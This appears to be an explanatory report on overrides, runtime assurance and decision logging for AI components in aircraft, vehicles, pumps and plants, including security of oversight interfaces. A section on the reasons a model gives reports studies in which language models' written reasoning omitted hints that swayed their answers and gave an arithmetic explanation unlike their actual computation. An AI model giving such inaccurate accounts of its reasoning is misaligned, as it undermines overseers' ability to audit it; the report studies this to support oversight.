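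Another reason to check a learned model at run time is that its safety is hard to prove in advance. Commercial aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years to fly that many hours. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda published in October, treats runtime enforcement as a practical complement to testing and verification while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach.

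### What Simplex cannot guarantee

The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the platform. If the brakes have worn, the car in the example needs more than 25 metres to stop, and the module switches too late. Over decades, an owner would have to recheck the model after every change to the engines, the weight or the pipework. The module also depends on its sensors, and it can enforce only limits that an engineer can write down, such as a distance or a temperature. If an AI chose the wrong dose for a patient but stayed within the pump's permitted range, the module would not intervene. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

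If engineers can prove that the fallback works in only a small range of conditions, the module will be overcautious and interrupt the AI when there is no real danger. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this for mobile robots by providing several fallback controllers and calculating, as the robot moves, which of them can recover it. Their system stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

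Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks at run time can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. The fallback proposes a path and a trusted checker tests it. If the path fails, the system follows the last one that passed. In their simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks did not collide, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checker still has to be proven correct, but it is a smaller piece of software than the fallback.

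Somebody must also decide when the AI gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original Simplex design never returns control to the AI, and adds a way to return it and retrain the AI after it fails. Returning control as soon as the danger passes can make the system switch repeatedly between controllers, which wears out actuators and alarms passengers. Some designs therefore keep the fallback in control until the platform has been stable for a set time or a person has looked at the problem. After an AI issues an unsafe command, waiting for a person seems the better default wherever the fallback can run for long enough.

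The main standard for this work is F3269 from ASTM International, which also published the hospital device standard ICE. ASTM first issued F3269 in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and revised it in 2021. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the first edition followed the Simplex pattern and allowed for several fallbacks, such as one to avoid the ground and another to avoid other aircraft. The revision also allowed for filters that adjust an unsafe command to the nearest safe one instead of switching controllers. The standard describes a method that aviation authorities can choose to accept, so it does not by itself oblige anyone to fit an override.

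### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the student over Arizona, works much like Simplex, with a human pilot in place of the unverified controller. Its development also shows how much the cost of an override depends on what a platform's original designers left room for.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that a quarter of the fighters the US Air Force had lost over 40 years were undamaged aircraft that pilots flew into the ground. Visual and spoken warnings had not solved the problem. They had to come early enough for the pilot to react, which at low altitude meant so many needless warnings that pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots who were disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious missed the useful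 warnings.

Auto GCAS can wait longer because it doesn't need time to react. It compares the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map and continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. If that path would come within a safety margin of the ground, it carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot.

Its designers gave it three requirements in strict order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system stays inactive. Hobbs and colleagues describe this order as critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and the system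 must also record every activation.

To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The team used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery after that point does not count as a nuisance.

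Engineers first built Auto GCAS in the mid-1980s to protect a test aircraft, and demonstrated it on an ordinary F-16 in 1998. According to Griffin and colleagues, the upgrades needed to fit it across the fleet were then too expensive. The Air Force substantially upgraded its newer F-16s between 2000 and 2005, after which Auto GCAS needed no new hardware. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that a medical officer, Colonel Pete Mapes, had meanwhile found that an earlier Air Force study of crashes left out the aircraft's flight hours. With the hours included, Mapes estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 in aircraft. Testing finished in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

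The Air Force began fitting the system to its later F-16s, Blocks 40 and 50, in 2014. Aviation Week's *Safety And Life Upgrades For USAF F-16s* counts 631 of them. The F-35 followed in 2019. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, and describes the system as a software update.

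### The spare slot in the older F-16s

The older F-16s had no software to update because their flight control computers were analogue. Electrical circuits, rather than a program, turned the pilot's movements into commands for the control surfaces. Griffin and colleagues counted about 1,400 such aircraft in 2012, 400 belonging to the US Air Force and 1,000 to other countries.

The engineers ruled out changing the analogue circuits, because they would have had to test the whole computer again for flight safety. A new digital computer would have cost far more than the budget allowed. But the original designers had divided the computer into four identical branches, so that it could survive a failure, and had left a spare card slot in each. The engineers put a digital processor in each spare slot and left the old circuit cards alone. In the resulting hybrid flight control computer, the digital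 processors add the recovery commands to the pilot's commands before they reach the old circuits, which still keep the aircraft stable.

The original designers had left empty slots but had not provided wiring for them. The engineers still had to replace the motherboard, rewire the power supplies, add two connectors to the front of the case, link the four new processors and connect the computer to the aircraft's data bus. But the spare space let them keep the part of the computer that would have been hardest to certify again.

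*Collision Avoidance Technology Expands to F-16 Aircraft* (Woodard, 2013) reports that by February 2013 the hybrid computer had flown nearly 100 recoveries in a simulator, with results very close to the digital version's. Lockheed Martin expected the Air National Guard's older F-16s to have the system in 2020. But the Air Force did not award the contract to convert the computers until 18 August 2022, according to HigherGov's *F-16 Hybrid Flight Control Computer (HFLCC)* (2020), a procurement notice with later updates. The contract went to BAE Systems, which made the original computer and owns the technical data.

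The contract covers up to 750 computers. Keller (2022), in *BAE Systems to upgrade Taiwan F-16 flight-control computer avionics*, reports that it is worth $92 million, or about $123,000 per computer if the Air Force orders all of them. The work should finish by June 2027. Keller reports that the computers are for Taiwan, but the official notice says they are for the US Air Force's own older aircraft. The notice is the better authority. However, 750 is well above the number of American aircraft that need one, so the total may include spares or computers for allies.

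By June 2027, nearly 13 years will have passed since the first digital F-16s received the system. The delay matters because the benefit depends on how long the aircraft keep flying. Griffin and colleagues estimated that the conversion would pay for itself after another 2.5 to 5.5 years of service, depending on how many aircraft the Air Force converted. Engineers had built working hybrid computers by 2012, but any aircraft that retired while waiting gained nothing from the design.

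### AI at the controls of an F-16

In Auto GCAS, a machine takes over from a person. The US test programme VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) reverses this arrangement, with a person taking over from an AI that flies an F-16. The programme uses six F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the first three arrived for modification in April 2024. According to *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026), the aircraft began flying in June 2026 so that pilots could check the new equipment, and an AI first controlled one in July.

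Svan (2026) reported in the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that a human pilot handles the take-off and stays in the cockpit, ready to take over at any time. The pilot uses one switch to move between human and AI control. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency that runs the programme with the Air Force, says the added equipment connects to the flight controls and mission systems without changing the aircraft's core software. The software that flew the aircraft before the AI was fitted is therefore still there when the pilot switches back.

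The added hardware is a safeguard in addition to the pilot. Officials have said it should keep the AI within its limits and within the speeds and manoeuvres the aircraft can safely perform, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026). Pilots can also start and stop particular algorithms in flight. The engineers had to add an automatic throttle because the AI had no other way to control the engine's thrust.

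VENOM shows that engineers can give an aircraft designed in the 1970s both an AI pilot and a switch to disconnect it. It is weaker evidence that the switch would protect an ordinary crew. VENOM's test pilots have only one job on the flight, which is to watch the AI, and they expect it to make mistakes. After 500 uneventful flights, a pilot busy with something else would be more like the distracted drivers in the simulators. DARPA wants human pilots eventually to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, and a person supervising several aircraft will have less time for each.

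### When disconnection is dangerous

Switching an AI off is safe only if the platform can do without it at that moment. An infusion pump giving an opioid can usually stop without immediate harm. If the same pump is giving noradrenaline to maintain a patient's blood pressure, stopping it can cause the pressure to collapse within minutes, so a single stop command cannot suit both drugs. With noradrenaline, the fallback has to keep the pump running at the last rate a clinician approved and alert staff.

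Vehicles differ in the same way. A car can usually brake to a halt, whereas an aeroplane might have to circle at a safe height. The F-16 is unstable by design, and no pilot could fly it without the flight control computer. Even "manual" control of an F-16 therefore goes through the computer, and an override that cut off all automation would destroy the aircraft.

Even a good fallback should stay inactive under some conditions, which engineers call *interlocks*. Auto GCAS must not begin a recovery during landing, while the aircraft is refuelling from a tanker, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to complete the manoeuvre. It must also stay inactive if a system it relies on has failed, because with wrong data about which way is up, it could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. Anyone designing an override needs to know these conditions, most of which depend on the platform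 rather than the AI.

Automation can also disconnect itself just when the instruments are least reliable. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was still flyable, but the startled crew pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. Less than five minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. A fallback that held the engine power and the angle of the nose steady for a minute would have given the crew time to work out what had happened.

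On the heated tank, the danger is in switching controllers. Suppose the AI has been holding the steam valve at 35%, while the old control program, running unused in the background, has drifted to a command of 90%. If the operator selects "AI off", the valve jumps from 35% to 90% in the middle of a batch. Control engineers prevent this with *bumpless transfer*. While the AI controls the valve, the old program keeps reading the actual valve position and adjusting its command to match, so it starts from 35% when it takes over. This is another reason to fit a position sensor on the valve.

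A fleet of plants that shares one fallback can also disturb the grid, as the German inverters could have, even if each plant switches over safely. Operators could stagger the switchovers by a few seconds or minutes, as long as each plant still switches over within the time its own hazard allows.

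## Recording what an AI component decided

After an operator overrides an AI's command, somebody has to find out why the AI gave it. A record of how the platform moved is seldom enough, because several different faults can produce the same movement.

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A record of speed, steering and brakes would have shown that the car kept going at around 40 miles an hour until it reached her, but not whether a sensor, the brakes or a software decision was at fault. The NTSB was able to determine this from Uber's software logs. The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier track each time the classification changed,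 so it never detected that she was crossing the road. When it did predict a collision, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay the designers had added to avoid reacting to false alarms.

Investigators could follow these steps because the software worked in stages and logged the result of each. A single network that turns camera images straight into steering commands has no labels or tracks to log, so investigators have only its inputs and outputs to work from.

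### What an auditor needs to know about a command

Suppose the AI on the heated tank commands the steam valve to open to 85% when the tank is at 79 °C, only a degree below its set point, and the batch overheats. The command looks absurd given the temperature recorded in the historian. An auditor trying to explain it would probably first ask which model was running.

A version name is weak evidence of which model was running, because a supplier can change a model without renaming it. The log can instead hold a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The configuration needs its own hash, covering the limits and set points and, for a language model, its standing instructions. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways in which AI systems fall short of the EU's AI law, and treats a log without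 the system's version as a separate failing from a log with missing events or fields. It places most logging failures at the design stage, when someone decides the log's format.

An AI component on a long-lived platform will change version many times. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues put a simulated robot that handles objects through six rounds of upgrades to its AI modules. When they installed every new version straight away, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations had reached 60% by the last round. Checking each version before installing it cut unsafe activations to zero, and the robot still completed 67.4% of its tasks. If such a robot's log left out version numbers, an auditor could easily blame the wrong module.

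The auditor also needs the inputs as the model received them. Between the sensor and the model, software converts units, smooths noise and fills gaps. If the network dropped the latest readings and the software substituted one from ten minutes earlier, the model may have received 71 °C while the historian stored 79 °C. A tap on the sensor wire would show only the 79 °C reading. The inputs therefore have to be copied at the last point before the model, which on many products only the AI's supplier can reach. Keeping the raw reading as well helps show whether the sensor or the software was at fault.

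The log should record the model's output and, if the model produces one, its confidence. A fall from its usual 90% to 55% would suggest that the input was unlike the data it was trained on, even if no one has checked whether the model is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 90%.

The model's output may differ from what happened. A limiter or a Simplex decision module might cut the requested valve opening from 85% to 60%, and the valve might stick at 40%, so the log should include all three numbers.

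If a person or device intervened, the log should show which one and when. Driouich and colleagues distinguish between disregarding an AI's output, overriding it and reversing it. On the tank, an operator might ignore a suggested set point, take over the valve, or close the valve after the AI has opened it. An auditor would judge the operator differently in each case.

All these entries need one time base, or clock errors like those in hospital devices will put them in the wrong order. The log should record both when the sensor took the reading and when the command went out, because a command that was sensible for a ten-minute-old temperature reading suggests a fault in the network rather than the model. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI system logging (number 24970), calls for entries to appear in the order events happened, where technically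 feasible. It also requires the technical documentation to justify the accuracy of the timestamps.

### Three levels of record

An owner can choose how much to record about each decision. The smallest record holds only the commands, with their source and time. A fuller one adds the model's inputs, outputs and version. The fullest also includes everything needed to rerun the decision: the model file, its supporting software, its internal memory and any random numbers it used.

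| Question about the tank | Commands only | Inputs and outputs | Enough to replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the AI or the operator open the valve? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the model receive a wrong temperature? | No | Yes, with the raw reading | Yes, with the raw reading |
| Has the model got worse since the spring? | Hardly | Yes, if someone knows the right answers | Yes, if someone knows the right answers |
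| Would it have asked for 85% at a true 79 °C? | No | Only if the log holds a similar case | Yes |
| Would last year's version have done the same? | No | Only if the log holds a similar case | Yes, if the owner kept that version |
| What happened inside the model? | No | No | In part |

People who oversee an AI component need different levels of detail in its logs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct single outputs in real time from developers who look for slow decline across many tasks and compliance staff who enforce rules and contracts. An operator can do a good deal with only the commands the component issued, but a developer looking for decline needs its inputs from many months, including months when nothing went wrong.

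Recorded inputs can also help an owner vet the next model. Qin and colleagues tested a procedure in which a new version first runs in *shadow*, receiving live inputs and computing commands that nobody carries out. Shadow running revealed 40% of upgrade regressions (cases where the new version was worse) that tests in an isolated sandbox had not shown. An owner with two years of recorded inputs could make a similar comparison before installing anything.

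The comparison is valid only until the two models' commands differ, because the recorded temperatures partly resulted from the old model's commands. If the new model would have opened the valve less at 14:03, the readings from 14:04 onwards do not show the temperatures it would have produced. To compare the models beyond that point, the owner needs a simulation of the tank.

### How much storage it takes

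The 25 hours that US rules now require of new cockpit voice recorders make a convenient yardstick. That is 90,000 seconds.

| Record | Bytes per second | 25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder: 256 twelve-bit words a second | 384 | about 35 MB |
| 200 four-byte signals, 50 times a second | 40,000 | 3.6 GB |
| Four video streams at 8 Mbit/s each | 4,000,000 | 360 GB |

The first two fit on a cheap memory card. Video takes a hundred times as much space as the signals, and even 360 GB may not be enough for an exact replay, because a stream of 8 Mbit/s is heavily compressed and loses detail that the model may have used. Uncompressed high-definition video from the same four cameras, at 30 frames a second and three bytes per pixel, would take about 67 terabytes (TB). Many models shrink the images before using them, so an owner can avoid most of that storage by recording the shrunken version.

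Storage drives also wear out. A typical 1 TB consumer drive is under warranty for about 600 TB of writes. Four continuous compressed video streams write 346 GB a day and would reach that limit in less than five years. A platform running continuously for 30 years would need six or seven such drives, so they have to be installed where someone can replace them.

The heated tank needs far less storage. An entry with 20 inputs, the command at each stage, the confidence, an override code, two timestamps and a hash takes about 150 bytes. Ten entries a second add up to 47 GB a year, so 20 years of entries would fit on a single 1 TB disk. Storage is a poor reason for keeping only the commands when the inputs are a few temperatures and pressures.

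### Recording around an event

Most owners will want to keep only the parts of the video that matter. In *triggered recording*, the recorder continuously overwrites a short buffer until an event causes it to save the buffer's contents. Saving the 20 seconds before an event and the 10 seconds after it takes 120 MB for the four video streams, so the 360 GB needed for 25 hours of continuous video could instead hold 3,000 events.

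Somebody has to define the events in advance. The ISO/IEC draft's list includes software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, signs of model drift and human interventions. A model can be confidently wrong about an ordinary-looking input without any of these occurring. By the time anyone notices the harm, the recorder may have overwritten the buffer many times, as happened to the cockpit recording from San Francisco in 2017.

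Triggers that depend on the platform are a partial remedy because they work regardless of the model's confidence. The recorder could save its buffer whenever the tank comes within two degrees of its limit, the decision module blocks a command, or an operator takes over. It could also save a few stretches at random so that developers can compare normal operation with the failures. Random samples should supplement the other records, since Driouich and colleagues consider logging by sampling alone a failing.

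The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and that what matters can change later. This is a strong reason to make the triggers adjustable in a recorder installed years before its AI. If a technician has to visit every site to change a trigger, the owner will face a smaller version of the German inverter problem.

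Saved events can also fill the memory. A loose sensor that triggers the recorder every minute would use up 3,000 places in just over two days. The recorder can limit this by keeping only the first few and the most recent examples of each kind of event. Once the memory is full, the recorder has to overwrite something or stop recording, and the draft requires the documentation to specify how the AI system reacts. A plant could block the next batch from starting under AI control until someone has copied the log, but an aircraft's controller should keep running in flight even if the memory is full.

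### Showing that nobody has changed the log

After an accident, the people who hold the log may have reason to alter it. A common safeguard is a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. If someone changes the command logged at 14:03 from 85% to 40%, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

A forger could quickly recalculate every later entry too. So the recorder also needs to send its latest hash at intervals to someone outside the company, such as an insurer or a regulator. A forger then can't rewrite the earlier entries without contradicting the outsider's copy. One 32-byte hash an hour adds up to about 280 kilobytes a year, and the outsider learns nothing about the plant because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data.

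This makes a log tamper-evident but not tamper-proof. Somebody can still destroy the log, or alter the entries made since the last hash went out. The chain also can't detect an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it. If the AI product misreports its inputs, the chain will preserve the error, so a separate tap on the sensor and valve wires is still worth having.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

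A replay feeds the recorded inputs to the recorded model and checks whether it produces the same command. The command often differs for reasons unrelated to the accident.

The log may lack earlier data that the model's output depended on. If the tank's model keeps a running average of the past six hours and the saved record begins ten minutes before the fault, the replay starts from the wrong average. A language model's output can depend on earlier messages or on retrieved documents that someone may have edited since. The recorder can save a snapshot of the model's memory every few minutes, so a replay can start from the last snapshot before the event. The ISO/IEC draft includes such snapshots among the things a log can hold.

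Different hardware can also change the result. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more figures, but a model performs millions or billions of additions, and two chips may do them in a different order. For a valve, the difference will usually be too small to measure. It matters more when a model chooses between two options that score almost the same, or when each output feeds into the next decision.

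Some models choose at random among likely outputs, so replaying a decision also requires the random numbers used. Turning off random choice doesn't always make a model repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times to a large open-weight language model with random choice switched off. They got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). The main cause was that the server handled requests in batches, and the size of the batch changed the order of the arithmetic. When the team rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. An owner can therefore get repeatable answers by accepting a slower model, at least where the owner controls the server.

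An AI component's decisions are harder to reconstruct when the model runs on its supplier's computers. The supplier may update the model without notice or withdraw it within a year or two, and the owner has no copy to run. Without the supplier's help, the owner can record only what the platform sent and what came back. Doing more requires a contract in which the supplier agrees to keep each version, with its software, for as long as the owner might have to investigate. On a platform with a 30-year life, the supplier may go out of business before that period ends.

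The owner can find most of these problems by replaying a day's decisions when the AI first goes into service. If the replayed commands match the originals to within an agreed margin, the record is probably complete. If they don't, the owner still has time to find out what is missing.

### The reasons a model gives

A language model's explanation of its decision is another output of the model and may not describe the computation that produced the command, so logging the explanation does not replace keeping other records of the decision.

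In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so an auditor can't assume that a longer explanation is more complete. Newer models will have different rates, so an owner would have to measure them for the installed model.

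*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by another Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features computed the approximate size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but didn't match the calculation the model had performed.

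Written reasons are still worth keeping because they take up little space and sometimes reveal a mistake, such as when a model wrongly writes that the tank is at 71 °C. An auditor with a replayable record can also test the explanation. If the model's stated reason was the low temperature, changing 71 to 79 and rerunning the decision should lower the command. If the command stays at 85%, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. This method also works on models that produce no text, though it shows only which inputs mattered, not how the model combined them.

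### What automated vehicles must record

Vehicle rules already require recorders for some automated driving, but these mostly record at the level of commands or below. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane while the driver attends to something else. Such a car must carry a *data storage system for automated driving*, which makes an entry each time the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason, such as the driver turning the wheel. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use at the time.

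A note to the regulation suggests a capacity of 2,500 entries, or about six months' driving, after which new entries replace the oldest. This tiny record is well suited to establishing whether the driver or the car was in control, but it leaves out what the cameras and radar detected. In the Tempe car, it would have shown that the software was driving and that a collision occurred, but very little about the 5.6 seconds before.

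Ordinary *event data recorders* save speed, braking and similar measurements around a crash, whoever is driving. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published a rule that lengthens the pre-crash record from five seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from twice a second to ten times. The longer record would cover the whole of the Tempe sequence, but it would show only the car's movement, not the software's decisions. China's mandatory standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026 and requires more, including a continuous stretch of data around a collision as well as time-stamped events.

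### The international logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970 is much broader than the vehicle rules because it covers all AI systems. National standards bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, which connects the logging requirements to EU law, was a stage behind, and neither was finished. The final draft may differ in detail from the version that went out for comment.

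That earlier version helps anyone who wants to build the recorder into the platform. It allows the logging component to be hardware or software, inside or outside the AI system, and it accepts entries from external observers. A tap and a recorder installed ten years before the AI could therefore supply part of a compliant log.

The ISO/IEC draft is less help to a buyer who wants to know exactly what to install. The FAA's recorder rule listed each parameter, but the draft makes risk the main test of which events to log. Inputs and outputs that matter for detecting events must be logged at a frequency that is technically feasible and allows the risk to be managed. An AI supplier and a plant owner could interpret that requirement very differently.

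The draft requires the supplier to document why some events count as relevant and others don't, justify any limits on memory and processing power, and specify the structure of the log data and the interfaces with other systems. The common data format in its annex is only an example, so an owner who wants to read every supplier's logs with one program would have to require that format in each contract.

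## Access and security: who may read the data or send commands

An interface that uses published formats and works with any AI frees an owner from depending on the AI's supplier, but it can also make an intruder's work much easier. On a long-lived platform, the interface's defences also become outdated. Someone who attacks a port built in 2026 thirty years later will have tools 30 years newer than its original protection, unless the owner has been able to replace that protection. This is the most serious technical objection to requiring oversight interfaces early, because a rule could put similar ports on thousands of machines and keep them there for decades.

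### The wiretap requirement in US telephone networks

American telephone companies have worked under a rule of this kind for 30 years. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires them to build networks in which government agencies with legal authority can intercept a customer's calls and see which numbers the customer is in contact with. According to a 2025 order from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats*, the law sets out what a network must be able to do but does not let police dictate its design. A company employee must switch on each interception. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband and internet telephone services, which few people had when Congress passed the law.

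In autumn 2024 the press reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into several of these companies. According to Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024), the group entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and may have spent months inside the systems that handle court-approved wiretaps. In November the FBI and CISA confirmed that intruders had stolen customers' call records, copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement, and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The FCC says that intruders infiltrated at least eight US companies.

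The public evidence does not show that the intruders got in through the wiretap systems, though security experts told Nextgov that CALEA needed rethinking. As of January 2025, the government had not disclosed the intruders' methods or the specific systems they had targeted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). An FBI official quoted in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024) described the wiretap systems as one of several targets. The FCC later attributed the attacks to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The companies would probably have lost their call records even without CALEA, but because of the law they also had systems that could reveal whom the government was investigating, which made a break-in more rewarding.

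Having an employee switch on each interception is a safeguard against police who act without a warrant, but it does little to stop an intruder from copying what the system has already collected.

The two sides of the FCC also disagree about whether the law requires companies to secure the rest of their networks. In January 2025 the agency ruled that CALEA obliges companies to prevent unlawful interception anywhere in their networks, and that they were unlikely to do so without basic measures such as changing default passwords. It reasoned that an intruder could reach even a well-protected switch through a weaker system nearby. Ten months later, under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the ruling. It concluded that the law covers only interceptions within a company's switching premises, and that voluntary cooperation was working better, since companies had agreed to patch faster and review who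 had access. Commissioner Anna Gomez called such promises "handshake agreements without teeth" in her dissent.

The point about weaker systems nearby also applies to a refinery, whichever side is right about the statute. A rule that requires an oversight interface should therefore state who must secure the network around it and who can enforce that duty. The rule should also let owners retire old versions of the interface. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon* partly blames government for requiring telephone companies to maintain old systems that are inherently hard to defend.

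### Reading a log and moving a valve

A monitoring tap, like a wiretap, copies information without changing it. An intruder who read the heated tank's event log could learn the recipe, the hours when nobody is on duty and the temperature at which the alarm sounds. This could cost the owner money and help someone plan an attack, but it would not let the intruder move the valve. The damage depends partly on how much of the log the owner keeps online, since 20 years of entries reveal more than a month's. The owner can keep older entries on a disk in a locked cupboard.

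A command path can let an intruder do physical harm. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes a 2017 attack on a refinery outside the United States. The indictment alleges that an employee of a Russian defence research institute and others installed malicious software on the refinery's automatic safety system. They allegedly designed the software to disable the safety system while the plant appeared to run normally. According to the indictment, it instead caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice.

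An intruder can misuse an override by disabling it, so that it fails when someone needs it, or by triggering it when nothing is wrong. The refinery's unwanted shutdowns were apparently accidental, and shutting down was the safe outcome there. An unwanted stop could be fatal in a pump giving noradrenaline or an aircraft in flight.

The danger grows when one command can reach a whole fleet. By disconnecting just over a third of the German solar capacity that shared one cut-off setting, an intruder could have caused a loss larger than the grid's reserves on any sunny day, without waiting for the frequency to rise. Anyone who took over a grid operator's account could gain similar reach through the communication port on new American generators. Generators can limit the damage by rejecting settings outside a fixed range. They can also wait a random few minutes before acting on a remote order to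 disconnect, though the delay would make the order much less useful in a real emergency.

### Links that carry data only outwards

The surest way to stop a tap from becoming a command path is to use a *data diode*, a link whose hardware can carry signals in only one direction. In a typical design, the plant's end has a light source but no detector and the far end has a detector but no source, so no change of settings can send a message back.

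*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from six other countries, suggests copying a plant's historian through a one-way link to a second historian in a buffer zone. Office computers can then query the copy without connecting to the plant. If the owner has to cut the plant off during an attack, the outward link can stay up so that people elsewhere can still monitor the process.

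Because the link carries data only one way, the receiving computer can't confirm that a message arrived or request it again. If the tank's recorder sends ten entries a second and the link loses one in 10,000, about 86 entries are lost each day. If the recorder sends every entry twice and the losses are independent, the link loses both copies of about three entries a year. Numbering the entries shows which ones are missing. A broken cable would lose both copies, so the recorder should also keep a copy of its own.

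A diode also blocks useful messages. The recorder can't get the time from an outside server, so it needs its own time source, such as a satellite receiver. Engineers can't adjust its triggers remotely, so an owner who wants to change what the recorder saves has to either send a technician or give up some of the protection.

NCSC warns that a diode controls only the direction of data. It does not check the content, so false readings can still pass through. The guidance also advises against fitting one diode in each direction and letting ordinary software manage the exchange, because this restores the two-way path that the diodes were meant to prevent.

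An AI that commands the valve needs an inbound connection, but the owner can keep it separate from the logging connection. The NCSC advises that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over equipment. With separate connections, an intruder who takes over the log server can't use it to move the valve, and a faulty AI can't erase its own log. A hardware tap separates the two better than a mirror port, because a mirror port is a setting on a network switch that anyone who can log in to the switch can change. An engineer can easily undo the separation by letting the log server change a single set point, perhaps to save a walk to the control room, which makes the server part of the control system.

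### Keys and algorithms that grow old

A device that accepts commands needs a way to check who sent them. Commonly, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and the device checks the code before carrying out the command. A counter in the message lets the device reject a genuine command, such as one to open a valve, that an intruder has recorded and sent again.

The owner has to be able to replace an encryption key, because thieves may steal it or an employee may leave with a copy. Computers may also become fast enough to break the encryption method. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. A plant that began using the standard in 1985 and kept it for 30 years would have relied for the last 17 years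 on a method that outsiders were known to have broken.

NCSC therefore tells buyers to look for *crypto agility*, a product's ability to switch to new cryptographic algorithms during its life. A new algorithm may need more computing power, which is another reason to build in spare capacity.

Keeping most of the security off the platform may be more practical. NCSC says that obsolete products should not implement security controls, and recommends modern, easily replaceable equipment at the boundary of the control network. The platform could have a simple, documented port, and a separate gateway could hold the keys, check identities and filter commands. An owner who replaced the gateway every six years would use five in 30 years, usually without having to open the machine. The cable between the gateway and the port would remain unprotected, so it has to run where outsiders can't reach it. The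 gateway would also become a prime target, because everything would pass through it.

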